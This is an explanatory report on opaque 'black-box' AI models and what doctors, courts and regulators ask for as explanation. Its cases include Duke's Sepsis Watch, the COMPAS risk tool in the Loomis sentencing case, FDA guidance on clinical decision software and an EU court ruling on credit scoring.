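# Black-box AI and the demand for explanation in professional work

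## What a black box is and how a learned model is made

In science and engineering, a black box is a system that people know by its inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to programs that developers fit to examples instead of writing line by line. Such a program can be accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow from start to finish. Doctors, lawyers and lenders now use these programs, and many people in and around these professions want an explanation before they will rely on such a program. People disagree about whether an explanation is necessary and what sort would help.

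Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, illustrates the dispute. Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure, and it kills more hospital inpatients in the United States than anything else. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe building the tool in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). It went live in November 2018 and computes a risk score for each adult patient every hour from the electronic health record. When a patient's score passes 60%, the patient appears in red on an iPad, and the nurse monitoring it phones the emergency doctor in charge.

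A doctor who takes that call may well ask why, but the program gives the nurse no reasons for the score. The screen shows some facts about the patient that doctors chose as clinically relevant, but these don't explain the score. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which the Duke team modelled on drug labels, includes a warning that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for a high score. The team deliberately left reasons out and put its effort into testing the tool at its own hospital, because the rules for treating sepsis are the same whatever its cause and experts often disagree about who has it.

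Staff elsewhere have been less satisfied with alerts that come without an explanation. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a wearable sensor that tracks vital signs and notifies nurses of changes. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found the alerts too vague to act on, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

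### Where the term comes from

Engineers used the term "black box" long before people used it as a criticism. In Najafi's *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison*, Galison, a historian of science, traces it to radar work in the Second World War. It meant a circuit in a box that did a certain job and whose layout the user did not need to understand.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the idea of a black box to people. He was trying to build a device that would aim anti-aircraft guns at a bomber's future position, since a shell could take 20 seconds to arrive. Nobody could look into the cockpit, so Wiener treated the pilot and plane as one box. The device extrapolated from a statistical profile of the plane's movements over the previous tens of seconds. Galison recounts that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot did not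 predict another pilot very well. Hospitals have a similar problem when they use a model fitted to another hospital's patients.

*Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces the concept from electronic engineers to the cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things in the 1950s and 1960s. One of them, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, gave the problem its textbook form in 1956. An engineer has a sealed box with terminals for input and output and must work out what is inside without opening it. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide from the outside whether it was worth repairing. Ashby's investigator varies the inputs, records what follows and searches the record for regularities. If pushing a switch raises the box's hum from 240 to 480 cycles a second every time, the investigator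 has found one. Ashby insisted that the record contains everything anyone can learn about the box in this way. The record does not determine the mechanism, however, because many different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

*A General Black Box Theory* (Bunge, 1963) expressed the approach in mathematics that applies to any physical, biological or social system. Bunge unapologetically called the theory "superficial" because it ignores the structure of the box. Its purpose was to show what an investigator can and cannot do from the outside.

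For all these writers, then, "black box" described a way of studying something. A person can take that approach to a clock, a rat or a patient with brain damage, and it implies no criticism of the clock. (The sociologist Bruno Latour later gave the term yet another sense, for facts and machines so settled that nobody reopens them.)

In medical computing, "black box" became a criticism. In a chapter included in *Readings in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Clancey and Shortliffe, 1984), Kulikowski counted the "black box" approach of pattern-recognition programs from the late 1960s and early 1970s as a defect. These programs used a mathematical transformation to convert a patient's findings into a score, which was then the only basis for ranking diagnoses or treatments.

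By the end of the twentieth century, critics were calling neural networks black boxes, a charge discussed in *Neural Computation in Medicine* (Dybowski, 2000). As Dybowski reports it, the charge is that a non-specialist cannot understand how the network gets from a patient's data to its output, and that this makes the output unacceptable. The second claim does not follow from the first without further argument, and most of the disagreement since then has been about whether anyone can supply that argument.

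### How training produces a model

Engineers who build models from measurements kept a more neutral sense of the term. *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification* (Ljung, 2007) describes a black-box model as one estimated from data without specific insight into the process behind the data. The paper explains the procedure as a form of curve fitting, and the same steps apply to a sepsis model.

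The developer first collects examples. Each past patient *k* has a list of measurements, x<sub>k</sub>, and a known outcome, y<sub>k</sub>, which is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not. Duke's developers used 50,000 patient records, according to the press report *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Someone must also decide what counts as a 1. This is difficult for sepsis because medicine has several competing definitions, which identify different patients. The Duke team had to choose one, and every later figure for the model's accuracy is relative to that choice.

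Next comes a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Write it g(x, θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. Training means finding values of θ that bring the formula's outputs close to the known outcomes. In the most common version, the computer looks for the θ that makes the average squared error as small as possible over the N examples:

V(θ) = (1/N) · Σ (y<sub>k</sub> − g(x<sub>k</sub>, θ))²

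For most neural networks, no equation gives the best θ directly, so the computer starts from arbitrary values, changes them all slightly in whatever direction reduces V, and repeats this many times. It may stop at values that no small change would improve, even though much better ones exist. The developer never tells the computer which symptoms matter.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model has learned the real pattern, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can also reproduce accidents in the data. Ljung cites an old saying that four parameters are enough to draw an elephant, and one more will make it wag its tail. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and test the finished model on them. Duke's team held out a random 20% of its patients from 2014 and 2015, and later tested the model on six months of emergency visits from 2018.

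Whether the result is opaque depends on the formula. Doctors judge the severity of pneumonia with a score called CURB-65, which assigns one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor can add up the points at the bedside and explain exactly why a patient scored three.

The output of a simple neural network is also a sum, in this case a weighted sum of the outputs of its units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a constant and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Deep learning stacks layers of such units, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Suppose a network has just one layer of 1,000 units and takes 1,000 inputs, one of which is blood pressure. Each unit has 1,000 input weights, one constant and one output weight,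 so the network has 1,002,000 parameters. A developer can print them all, but no single parameter shows how much blood pressure matters, because blood pressure affects the output through every unit, by an amount that varies with the other 999 inputs.

The two kinds of model are closely related. Dybowski points out that a network with no middle layer, given the right output curve and error measure, is identical to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that assigns each input one weight. Models gradually become more opaque as developers add units and layers. Duke's model is already quite opaque. It combines a network that processes measurements in sequence with a statistical method for handling gaps between them, and Sendak and colleagues accept that its users cannot understand the whole model.

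A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer and act on requests. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) describes what exactly results from this training as still partly a mystery to engineers. The model produces open-ended text instead of one score, so it is harder to define a correct output. The text can also include fluent reasons for an answer, whether or not they match the computation that produced it.

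### How developers measure a model

Validation means measuring a system's performance on cases it was not built from, ideally in the setting where people will use it. For a program that flags patients, two figures matter most. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Take 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have sepsis:

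| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is 790 out of 950, about 83%. A doctor on the telephone cares about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

Sendak and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 20% for Sepsis Watch at its 60% threshold. A score above 60% sounds like better than even odds, but only about one in five patients flagged red had sepsis. The doctor should not read the score as a literal probability. Learning this requires a count of outcomes but no explanation of any individual score.

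The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, it falls to about 5%. A hospital that adopts a tool and relies on its published figures may get far more false alarms than it expected.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms, which staff soon tire of. An earlier warning system at Duke produced over 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and 86% of its notifications were cancelled. For Sepsis Watch, clinicians reviewed patient charts several times before setting the threshold, and the team put a nurse between the alert and the doctor.

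Developers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Duke's model reached 0.88 on the held-out patients and 0.94 on the later visits. These are strong results, but both come from records of the hospital that supplied the training data, and neither measures whether patients did better because of the calls. The team registered a clinical trial in advance to measure that.

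### What it means to understand a model

A system is opaque to a particular person when that person lacks the knowledge needed to see how it produced its output. A model is interpretable when it is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow how it computes its output. Any doctor can follow CURB-65, for example. Dybowski's definition of interpretability also refers to the model's intended users, which is sensible because a formula that is plain to a statistician may be no use to a ward nurse.

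A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. Suppose Duke had added a second program that printed "fast heart rate, high white cell count" beside each red card. Doctors would probably have welcomed it. But the list could make medical sense and still be wrong about why the network raised the score. The network might have done so mainly because someone had ordered a particular blood test. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and a doctor who sees only the list can't tell whether a plausible explanation is also faithful.

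### Trust and trustworthiness

Sendak and colleagues define trust as a person's belief that a system is appropriate and accurate. A person can hold this belief with or without good reason, whereas trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Doctors who trust a poor system will accept its output when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. If they distrust a good system, they will ignore alarms that could have saved a patient.

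The Duke team worked both on making its tool deserve trust and on getting people to trust it, and its account tends to blur the two. Testing on later patients, appointing an outside safety board and discussing in advance whether to switch the tool off all bear on whether it deserves trust. One-to-one training sessions and talks at faculty meetings mostly bear on whether people trust it. Nurses did much of the persuading. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes how the nurses managed professional hierarchies and thought strategically about how to convey a risk score to a doctor. A tactful call may persuade a doctor when a blunt one would not, but it doesn't change the score's accuracy. Explanations can likewise make people more confident in a model without improving it.

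People disagree about what trust in an opaque system should rest on. On the strictest view, people should make high-stakes decisions only with models they can understand. A rival view is that validated performance is enough, whether or not anyone understands how the model works. Others would keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its outputs. The main positions were already present by 2000, when Dybowski wrote about clinicians who refused even highly accurate models they could not interpret, about approving networks based on extensive testing, and about extracting readable rules from trained networks. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019), one expert calls the whole problem "a myth" because clinicians already use MRI scanners they do not understand, while a group of physicians and researchers objects to tools that deliver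 verdicts with no justification.

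## What the metaphor gets right and wrong about AI systems

People use the term "black box" for systems that are opaque for different reasons. Most doctors could not explain how an MRI scanner works, but a hospital physicist could explain it to them. A large neural network has no such expert, since even its developers cannot fully follow how it gets from an input to an output. A company that sells a scoring formula may understand it perfectly but refuse to disclose it.

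In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, as Doboszewski and Elder recount in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). The first is secrecy by a company or a state. The second is a lack of technical skill, when the information is available but the person looking at it cannot read it. The third is the scale and complexity of the models themselves, which can keep even experts with full access from understanding them.

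These sources of opacity have different remedies. A company can end secrecy by publishing its formula, and someone who can't read the formula can hire a statistician. Neither step helps much with a network that even the statistician can't follow.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

The best-known example of secrecy is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe designed to help corrections departments supervise and treat offenders. It uses information from a person's criminal file and an interview to give separate scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the inputs.

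In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), heard by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing him. Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed sentences totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

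Loomis argued that a judge must base a sentence on accurate information, and that a defendant cannot check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that Loomis could see the scores and check much of the information behind them. The report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's history, including 12 earlier arrests, and Loomis could dispute any that were wrong.

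This answers only part of the complaint. A defendant who corrects an arrest count still can't tell how much the score should change, or show that the formula gives arrests too much weight. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that the formula treated it as a risk factor, and the state that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court decided that using gender made the scores more accurate, and rejected this objection too without establishing whose description was right.

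The justices attached conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores has to warn the judge about the secrecy. It also has to warn that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, which counted against Loomis.

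Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

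Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to criticise a tool accurately. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula and found that the score did not seem to vary linearly with age. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship in an analysis that found a dependence on race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted a curved age effect instead, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. But they had to hypothesise the curve, so their reconstruction is also an informed guess. ProPublica had also reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed that too, but outsiders can check it just by counting scores and outcomes, without assuming anything about the formula.

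The company, which now trades as equivant, has itself complained about such mistakes. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* objects to an academic article that said the risk score uses 137 inputs, when it doesn't use most of them. Publishing the formula would have prevented the error.

One argument for secrecy is that people who know a formula can manipulate its results. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on another proprietary tool for assessing offenders, argues that someone can also tamper with a secret model by studying how its outputs respond to its inputs.

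COMPAS is probably not too complex to understand. Doboszewski and Elder cite it as a black box only to people without access, because its documentation indicates that people could follow the model if they saw it, and researchers have matched its accuracy with very simple rules.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

The standard philosophical definition of opacity allows the same formula to be opaque to Loomis but not to Northpointe's engineers. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. COMPAS was opaque to Loomis but not essentially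 so, since Northpointe could have explained the formula to him in one document. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which perform so many calculations so fast that no group of people could check them all.

The definition does not specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to include. If the relevant elements of a neural network are its parameters, an engineer who has the model file can look up any of them. If they are the patterns the network has learned to detect, which often don't correspond to single parameters, the same engineer may know very few.

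Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that which elements are relevant depends on a person's role. The paper's example is a bank that uses a learned model to estimate the risk of lending to each applicant. The teller who enters the data needs to know that a date of birth starts with the year. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts affected the estimate, and a regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. An engineer who has to fix that association needs to find the variables inside the model that produce it.

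The same model can be transparent enough for the teller and opaque to the engineer, who knows far more about it. Zednik concludes that many people need to "look out" at the world the data describe more than they need to look inside the machine. This is a useful correction, but it fits the regulator less well than the teller, because foreign-born applicants might also have lower incomes on average, and someone would have to probe the model to find out whether it relies on birthplace or income.

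### The rule, the code and the run

Even a skilled person with full access to a system can understand some aspects of it but not others. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Functional transparency means knowing the overall rule, or algorithm, that turns inputs into outputs. With CURB-65, the pneumonia score, the rule is to add one point for each of five criteria the patient meets.

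Structural transparency means knowing how the program's code carries out the rule. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what calculation they wanted and ran it in two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in their field had known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. Creel also cites risk scores that count earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that, and a person who knows only the rule and the code will not notice. Meskhidze, in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, includes a model's training data in run transparency.

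Creel's main claim is that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone with the parameters of an image classifier can trace how each unit responds to a new picture, all the way to the final label, and in that sense can see how the code works. But this person may not know what rule the network has learned or how much each unit contributed. The developers understand the training procedure, but that is a separate algorithm from the one that training produces.

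The table applies these distinctions to COMPAS and three other systems: a neural network that a hospital buys from a vendor to read X-rays, a language model whose developer has published its weights (the network's parameters) for anyone to download, and a language model that people can use only through a company's service.

| System | Source of opacity | Who knows the overall rule | Who can read the code and parameters | Who can see what happened in one case |
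|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secrecy | The company | The company | The defendant sees the scores and can check many inputs; the company can see the calculation |
| Hospital image classifier | Scale, usually with secrecy | Nobody in full | The vendor | The hospital sees the image and the label; the vendor can record the steps between |
| Language model with public weights | Scale | Nobody in full | Anyone with the skill | Anyone who runs a copy can record every step |
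| Language model behind a company's service | Scale and secrecy | Nobody in full | The company | The user sees the request and the reply; the company can record the rest |

A court could have ordered Northpointe to hand over its formula, which would have given Loomis what he asked for. The same order to the vendor of the X-ray network would produce a file of numbers, because the vendor has no readable statement of the rule.

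Publishing a language model's weights ends one kind of secrecy but doesn't solve the problem of scale. A university laboratory with enough computing power can run the model and record every intermediate number. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, but the laboratory can control the random choices and repeat a run. It often can't inspect the training text, because many developers who publish weights don't release the data. A lawyer with no technical training gains nothing directly from the weights, but may benefit from what specialists find.

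The user of a company's service knows much less about each run. The company may add instructions that the user never sees, or replace the model with a newer version. A lawyer who asks the service the same question in March and June may be using two different systems. The company's engineers can see these changes, but they have the same trouble as everyone else stating what rule the model has learned.

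### What reading every parameter leaves out

The black-box metaphor is right in one important way, because a person can have every parameter of a large network and still not know why it produced a particular output.

Part of the difficulty is the time it would take to follow a language model's computation by hand. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore performs about 14 billion operations each time. A person who did one operation every second without sleeping would need more than 440 years to finish them.

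Creel argues that more time would not solve the whole problem, contrary to Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. After 440 years the person would have the word and a correct record of every multiplication, but the record would not show which multiplications mattered or what they achieved together. The same is true of a printout of the much smaller network described earlier. Creel agrees with Burrell that the problem comes from a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of variables and the scale on which people reason.

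Many methods are complicated but can still be explained. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, contrasts neural networks with genome-wide association studies, which search the genomes of many people for variants associated with a disease. The statistics in these studies are very complex, but a teacher can explain them piece by piece, and a student who understands the pieces will understand the whole. A deep network spreads its computation over millions of parameters, with no obvious pieces to explain. This contrast is a little too sharp now that researchers have identified some meaningful parts inside language models, but those parts took considerable work to find and don't fully explain the models.

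The gap has practical consequences. Creel describes a plan to use deep learning to help decide which collisions to keep at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Of the 600 million collisions the detectors register each second, the experiment keeps about 100. Physicists would not be able to reconstruct why the network kept one collision and discarded another. Some of them wanted a procedure they could check, and called the change "a nightmare".

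### Where the metaphor misleads

The metaphor fits the systems in the table poorly because a box is either open or shut, while people can know some parts of a system and not others. Loomis knew many of the inputs to COMPAS and all of its scores, but none of its weights. Humphreys's definition has a similar fault if people apply it strictly, because it counts a process as opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. That seems plainly right, so a general demand to "open the black box" is too vague to act on. The person making it might want the training data, the code, the reasons for one decision or a study of accuracy, and a company could supply any of these without the others.

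The metaphor also suggests that whoever opens the box will understand what is inside. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. The writer Kathrin Passig points out in Eurozine that an opened box "contains more black boxes". Even a simple program relies on other people's code, which runs on other software and finally on chips that engineers design with yet more software.

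The strength of this objection depends on the system. It is strong against anyone who expects published weights to explain a language model, but much weaker against Loomis, because a statistician could probably have read the COMPAS formula and told the court how it used gender.

People can also learn a good deal about a system without opening it. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, mention drivers who developed tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. They are doing roughly what Ashby's investigator did with the sealed box, and they run the same risk. A tactic may stop working if it depended on something they never discovered.

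Longo and Kudina mainly object that the metaphor makes an algorithm look like a self-contained object with its politics hidden inside. People who accept it will look for the source of an injustice in the code and pay less attention to the institutions around it. The Loomis case supports them. Someone chose to compare defendants with a national sample, and Wisconsin adopted the tool before completing a validation study on its own population. The tool was meant for corrections staff but reached sentencing judges, and the state's highest court declined to accept the company's brief. Reading the formula would not have revealed any of these decisions. At Duke, too, the choice of a sepsis definition and the 60% threshold did much to determine which patients the nurse called about.

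Elkus makes a similar argument more bluntly in *All Boxes Are Black*. People decide what information to put into a machine and where to use the machine, often while working inside large, impersonal bureaucracies. Elkus is not surprised that the machines are impersonal too, and worries that talk of mysterious boxes distracts people from the consequences of their own choices.

Longo and Kudina go further and call it a category mistake to equate disclosing code with political meaning. They are right that a published formula does not tell anyone whether its use is fair. But code and political meaning are more closely connected than this suggests. Loomis needed a technical fact, whether COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, to argue about whether his sentence was just.

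### An ordinary condition of technology

Some critics say the metaphor makes AI look unusual, when hardly anyone understands the technology they use. Passig traces worries about incomprehensible software back to well before modern machine learning. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that people might not understand a machine's behaviour until long after their criticism could be useful. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that large programs were becoming the work of many programmers, none of whom understood the whole. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of a 1976 book to incomprehensible programs. He later gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy, and doubted that anyone could ever properly understand programs of that kind. Globus had about 10,000 lines of code, roughly a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013.

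Elkus extends the point to everything people deal with, arguing that nobody could observe how an object responds to every possible situation. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber notes that human minds are opaque too.

Bruno Latour's use of the term makes the condition look even more ordinary. For Latour, people treat a machine as a black box because it works. While it runs well, its users need to think only about its inputs and outputs, so its success makes its workings more obscure. The MRI scanner is a black box in this sense, since doctors rely on it and rarely have reason to ask a physicist about it unless it starts to produce strange images.

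COMPAS is hardly a black box in Latour's sense, meaning something people have stopped questioning, because lawyers, journalists and statisticians have argued about it for years. Critics who call an AI system a black box often mean that people should not be allowed to stop questioning it, which is nearly the opposite of what Latour described. Someone who replies that doctors already use plenty of black boxes has usually switched from the critics' sense to Latour's.

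The comparison with older technology is partly fair, because opacity in computing did not begin with neural networks. Creel discusses climate models that scientists have built up over many years, with patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory. Nobody fully understands how such a model behaves as a whole, even if it contains no machine learning.

Neural networks still differ from a scanner. Engineers designed the scanner's parts to do particular jobs, and a hospital can find people who know what each part is for. Even in the huge programs Weizenbaum described, a programmer wrote each line for a reason, although that person may since have left. Training sets a neural network's individual parameters to reduce error, so nobody chose any of them for a reason. A hospital that gets a puzzling result from such a network therefore can't get it explained by tracking down the right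 engineer.

### Whether to keep the term

Elkus would prefer people to use the term less, but accepts it as a practical contrivance. The best defence of the term is its original meaning, a way of studying a system from the outside, because many professionals are in that position. The doctor on the telephone at Duke, the judge with a COMPAS report and the lawyer who types a question into a chatbot have a record of inputs and outputs and little else. The term is a reminder that many different mechanisms could have produced the same record.

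The source of the opacity may make no immediate difference to a person in that position. Loomis could not dispute the weight that COMPAS gave to arrests, and he would have been no better able to do so if Northpointe had been willing to explain the formula but unable to. A term that covers both situations helps describe what they have in common. It also guards against the comparison with scanners, which can make it sound as if the manufacturer could explain a large network if asked.

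This defence depends on people saying in what sense a system is a black box. A hospital manager who hears only that an X-ray model is a black box has learned very little. If the vendor won't reveal which patients' images it trained the model on, the manager can demand that information before signing a contract. If nobody can state the rule the model has learned, the vendor can't provide it, and the hospital has to decide what other evidence would be good enough.

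## What professionals and the law want when they ask for an explanation

When someone asks for an explanation, what evidence is good enough depends on how they plan to use it. A doctor who asks why a program flagged a patient is usually deciding whether to act on the flag. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and how to get approved next time. A judge has to decide whether a jury should hear about a program's output at all, and a bank has to answer for the losses its models cause. All of them may ask for an "explanation", but the law entitles them to different things, and in some cases evidence of accuracy can take the place of an explanation.

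### Checking a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps professionals diagnose or treat disease, but Congress created an exemption for some of this software in 2016. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so a network that reads X-rays cannot qualify. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment instead of replacing it. The fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, is that the developer must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment.

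To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the inputs, how to obtain them and the data quality required. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing or unexpected in the record.

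Very little of this concerns how the model works internally. The FDA does add that it helps doctors to see how the logic applied to a particular patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline. This is easy for software that applies a guideline but much harder for a neural network.

One of the FDA's examples of failure is a program that reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The program still fails, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information from the record the program considers. The developer doesn't disclose whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or how they varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. And nothing shows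 the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation. Only the last fault is about how the model reached its output, and a developer could fix the other two with better documentation.

A doctor who can't review the basis may still be able to use the program. Failing the criterion makes the software a device, so the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The exemption therefore works as a kind of trade, in which the agency mostly leaves software alone if doctors can check it for themselves and otherwise does the checking. (The guidance is not binding, and a developer can try to satisfy the law in some other way.)

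Giving reasons doesn't always exempt software from FDA regulation. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. It lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a regulated device, so a tool like Sepsis Watch would fall under the FDA's rules even if it listed reasons beside every red card.

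### What clinicians ask for

In interviews, clinicians ask for things that only partly match the FDA's list. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) interviewed 10 clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which of a patient's features had produced an output, so that they could compare those features with their own view of the patient and use them to justify decisions to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know when a model was likely to be wrong.

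Pathologists in another study asked more about the tool as a whole. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, spoke to 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a neural network's predictions for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the program's strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do and whether it tended to grade tumours more severely or more leniently than they would. They would want to know roughly the same things about a new colleague before asking for a second opinion. A developer could answer most of these questions by counting the program's results, without explaining individual predictions.

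Clinicians who already use a tool may care even less about how it works. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians who worked with a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis. They had come to trust it without a deep understanding of machine learning, because of their own experience with it and because experts had validated and endorsed it.

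The three groups had different jobs and different tools, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Perhaps people ask for reasons when they imagine using an unfamiliar model and ask for less explanation once they have seen it work. But these studies covered 51 people in total, and a study of a tool's users may miss people who have given up on it. Interviews also can't show whether the reasons clinicians ask for would improve their decisions.

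### Contesting a decision

A patient and a doctor usually both want the program to be right. But when a company turns someone down, the company may be content with a decision that the person thinks is wrong.

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

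CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, although the company had told her nothing new. When she challenged that refusal, the Vienna court noticed that the information the company had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment that lost her the contract had found the opposite.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the company should disclose: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company was telling the truth.

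The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in terms she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The GDPR does not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm, but the company can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse an explanation.

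The judges reasoned that CK needed the information because the GDPR lets a person express a view on an automated decision and contest it, and someone who doesn't know the reasons can't do this effectively. In this report's terms, the words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. The claim about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not account for the result. The Court of Justice held that the company would have to explain any such discrepancy.

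The Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. She could then correct her address history if it was wrong, or wait and apply again. The company could work this out by changing the inputs and running the model again, without anyone having to understand its parameters. However, several different changes might each have reversed the decision, and if the company may choose which one to mention, it can leave out the most embarrassing one.

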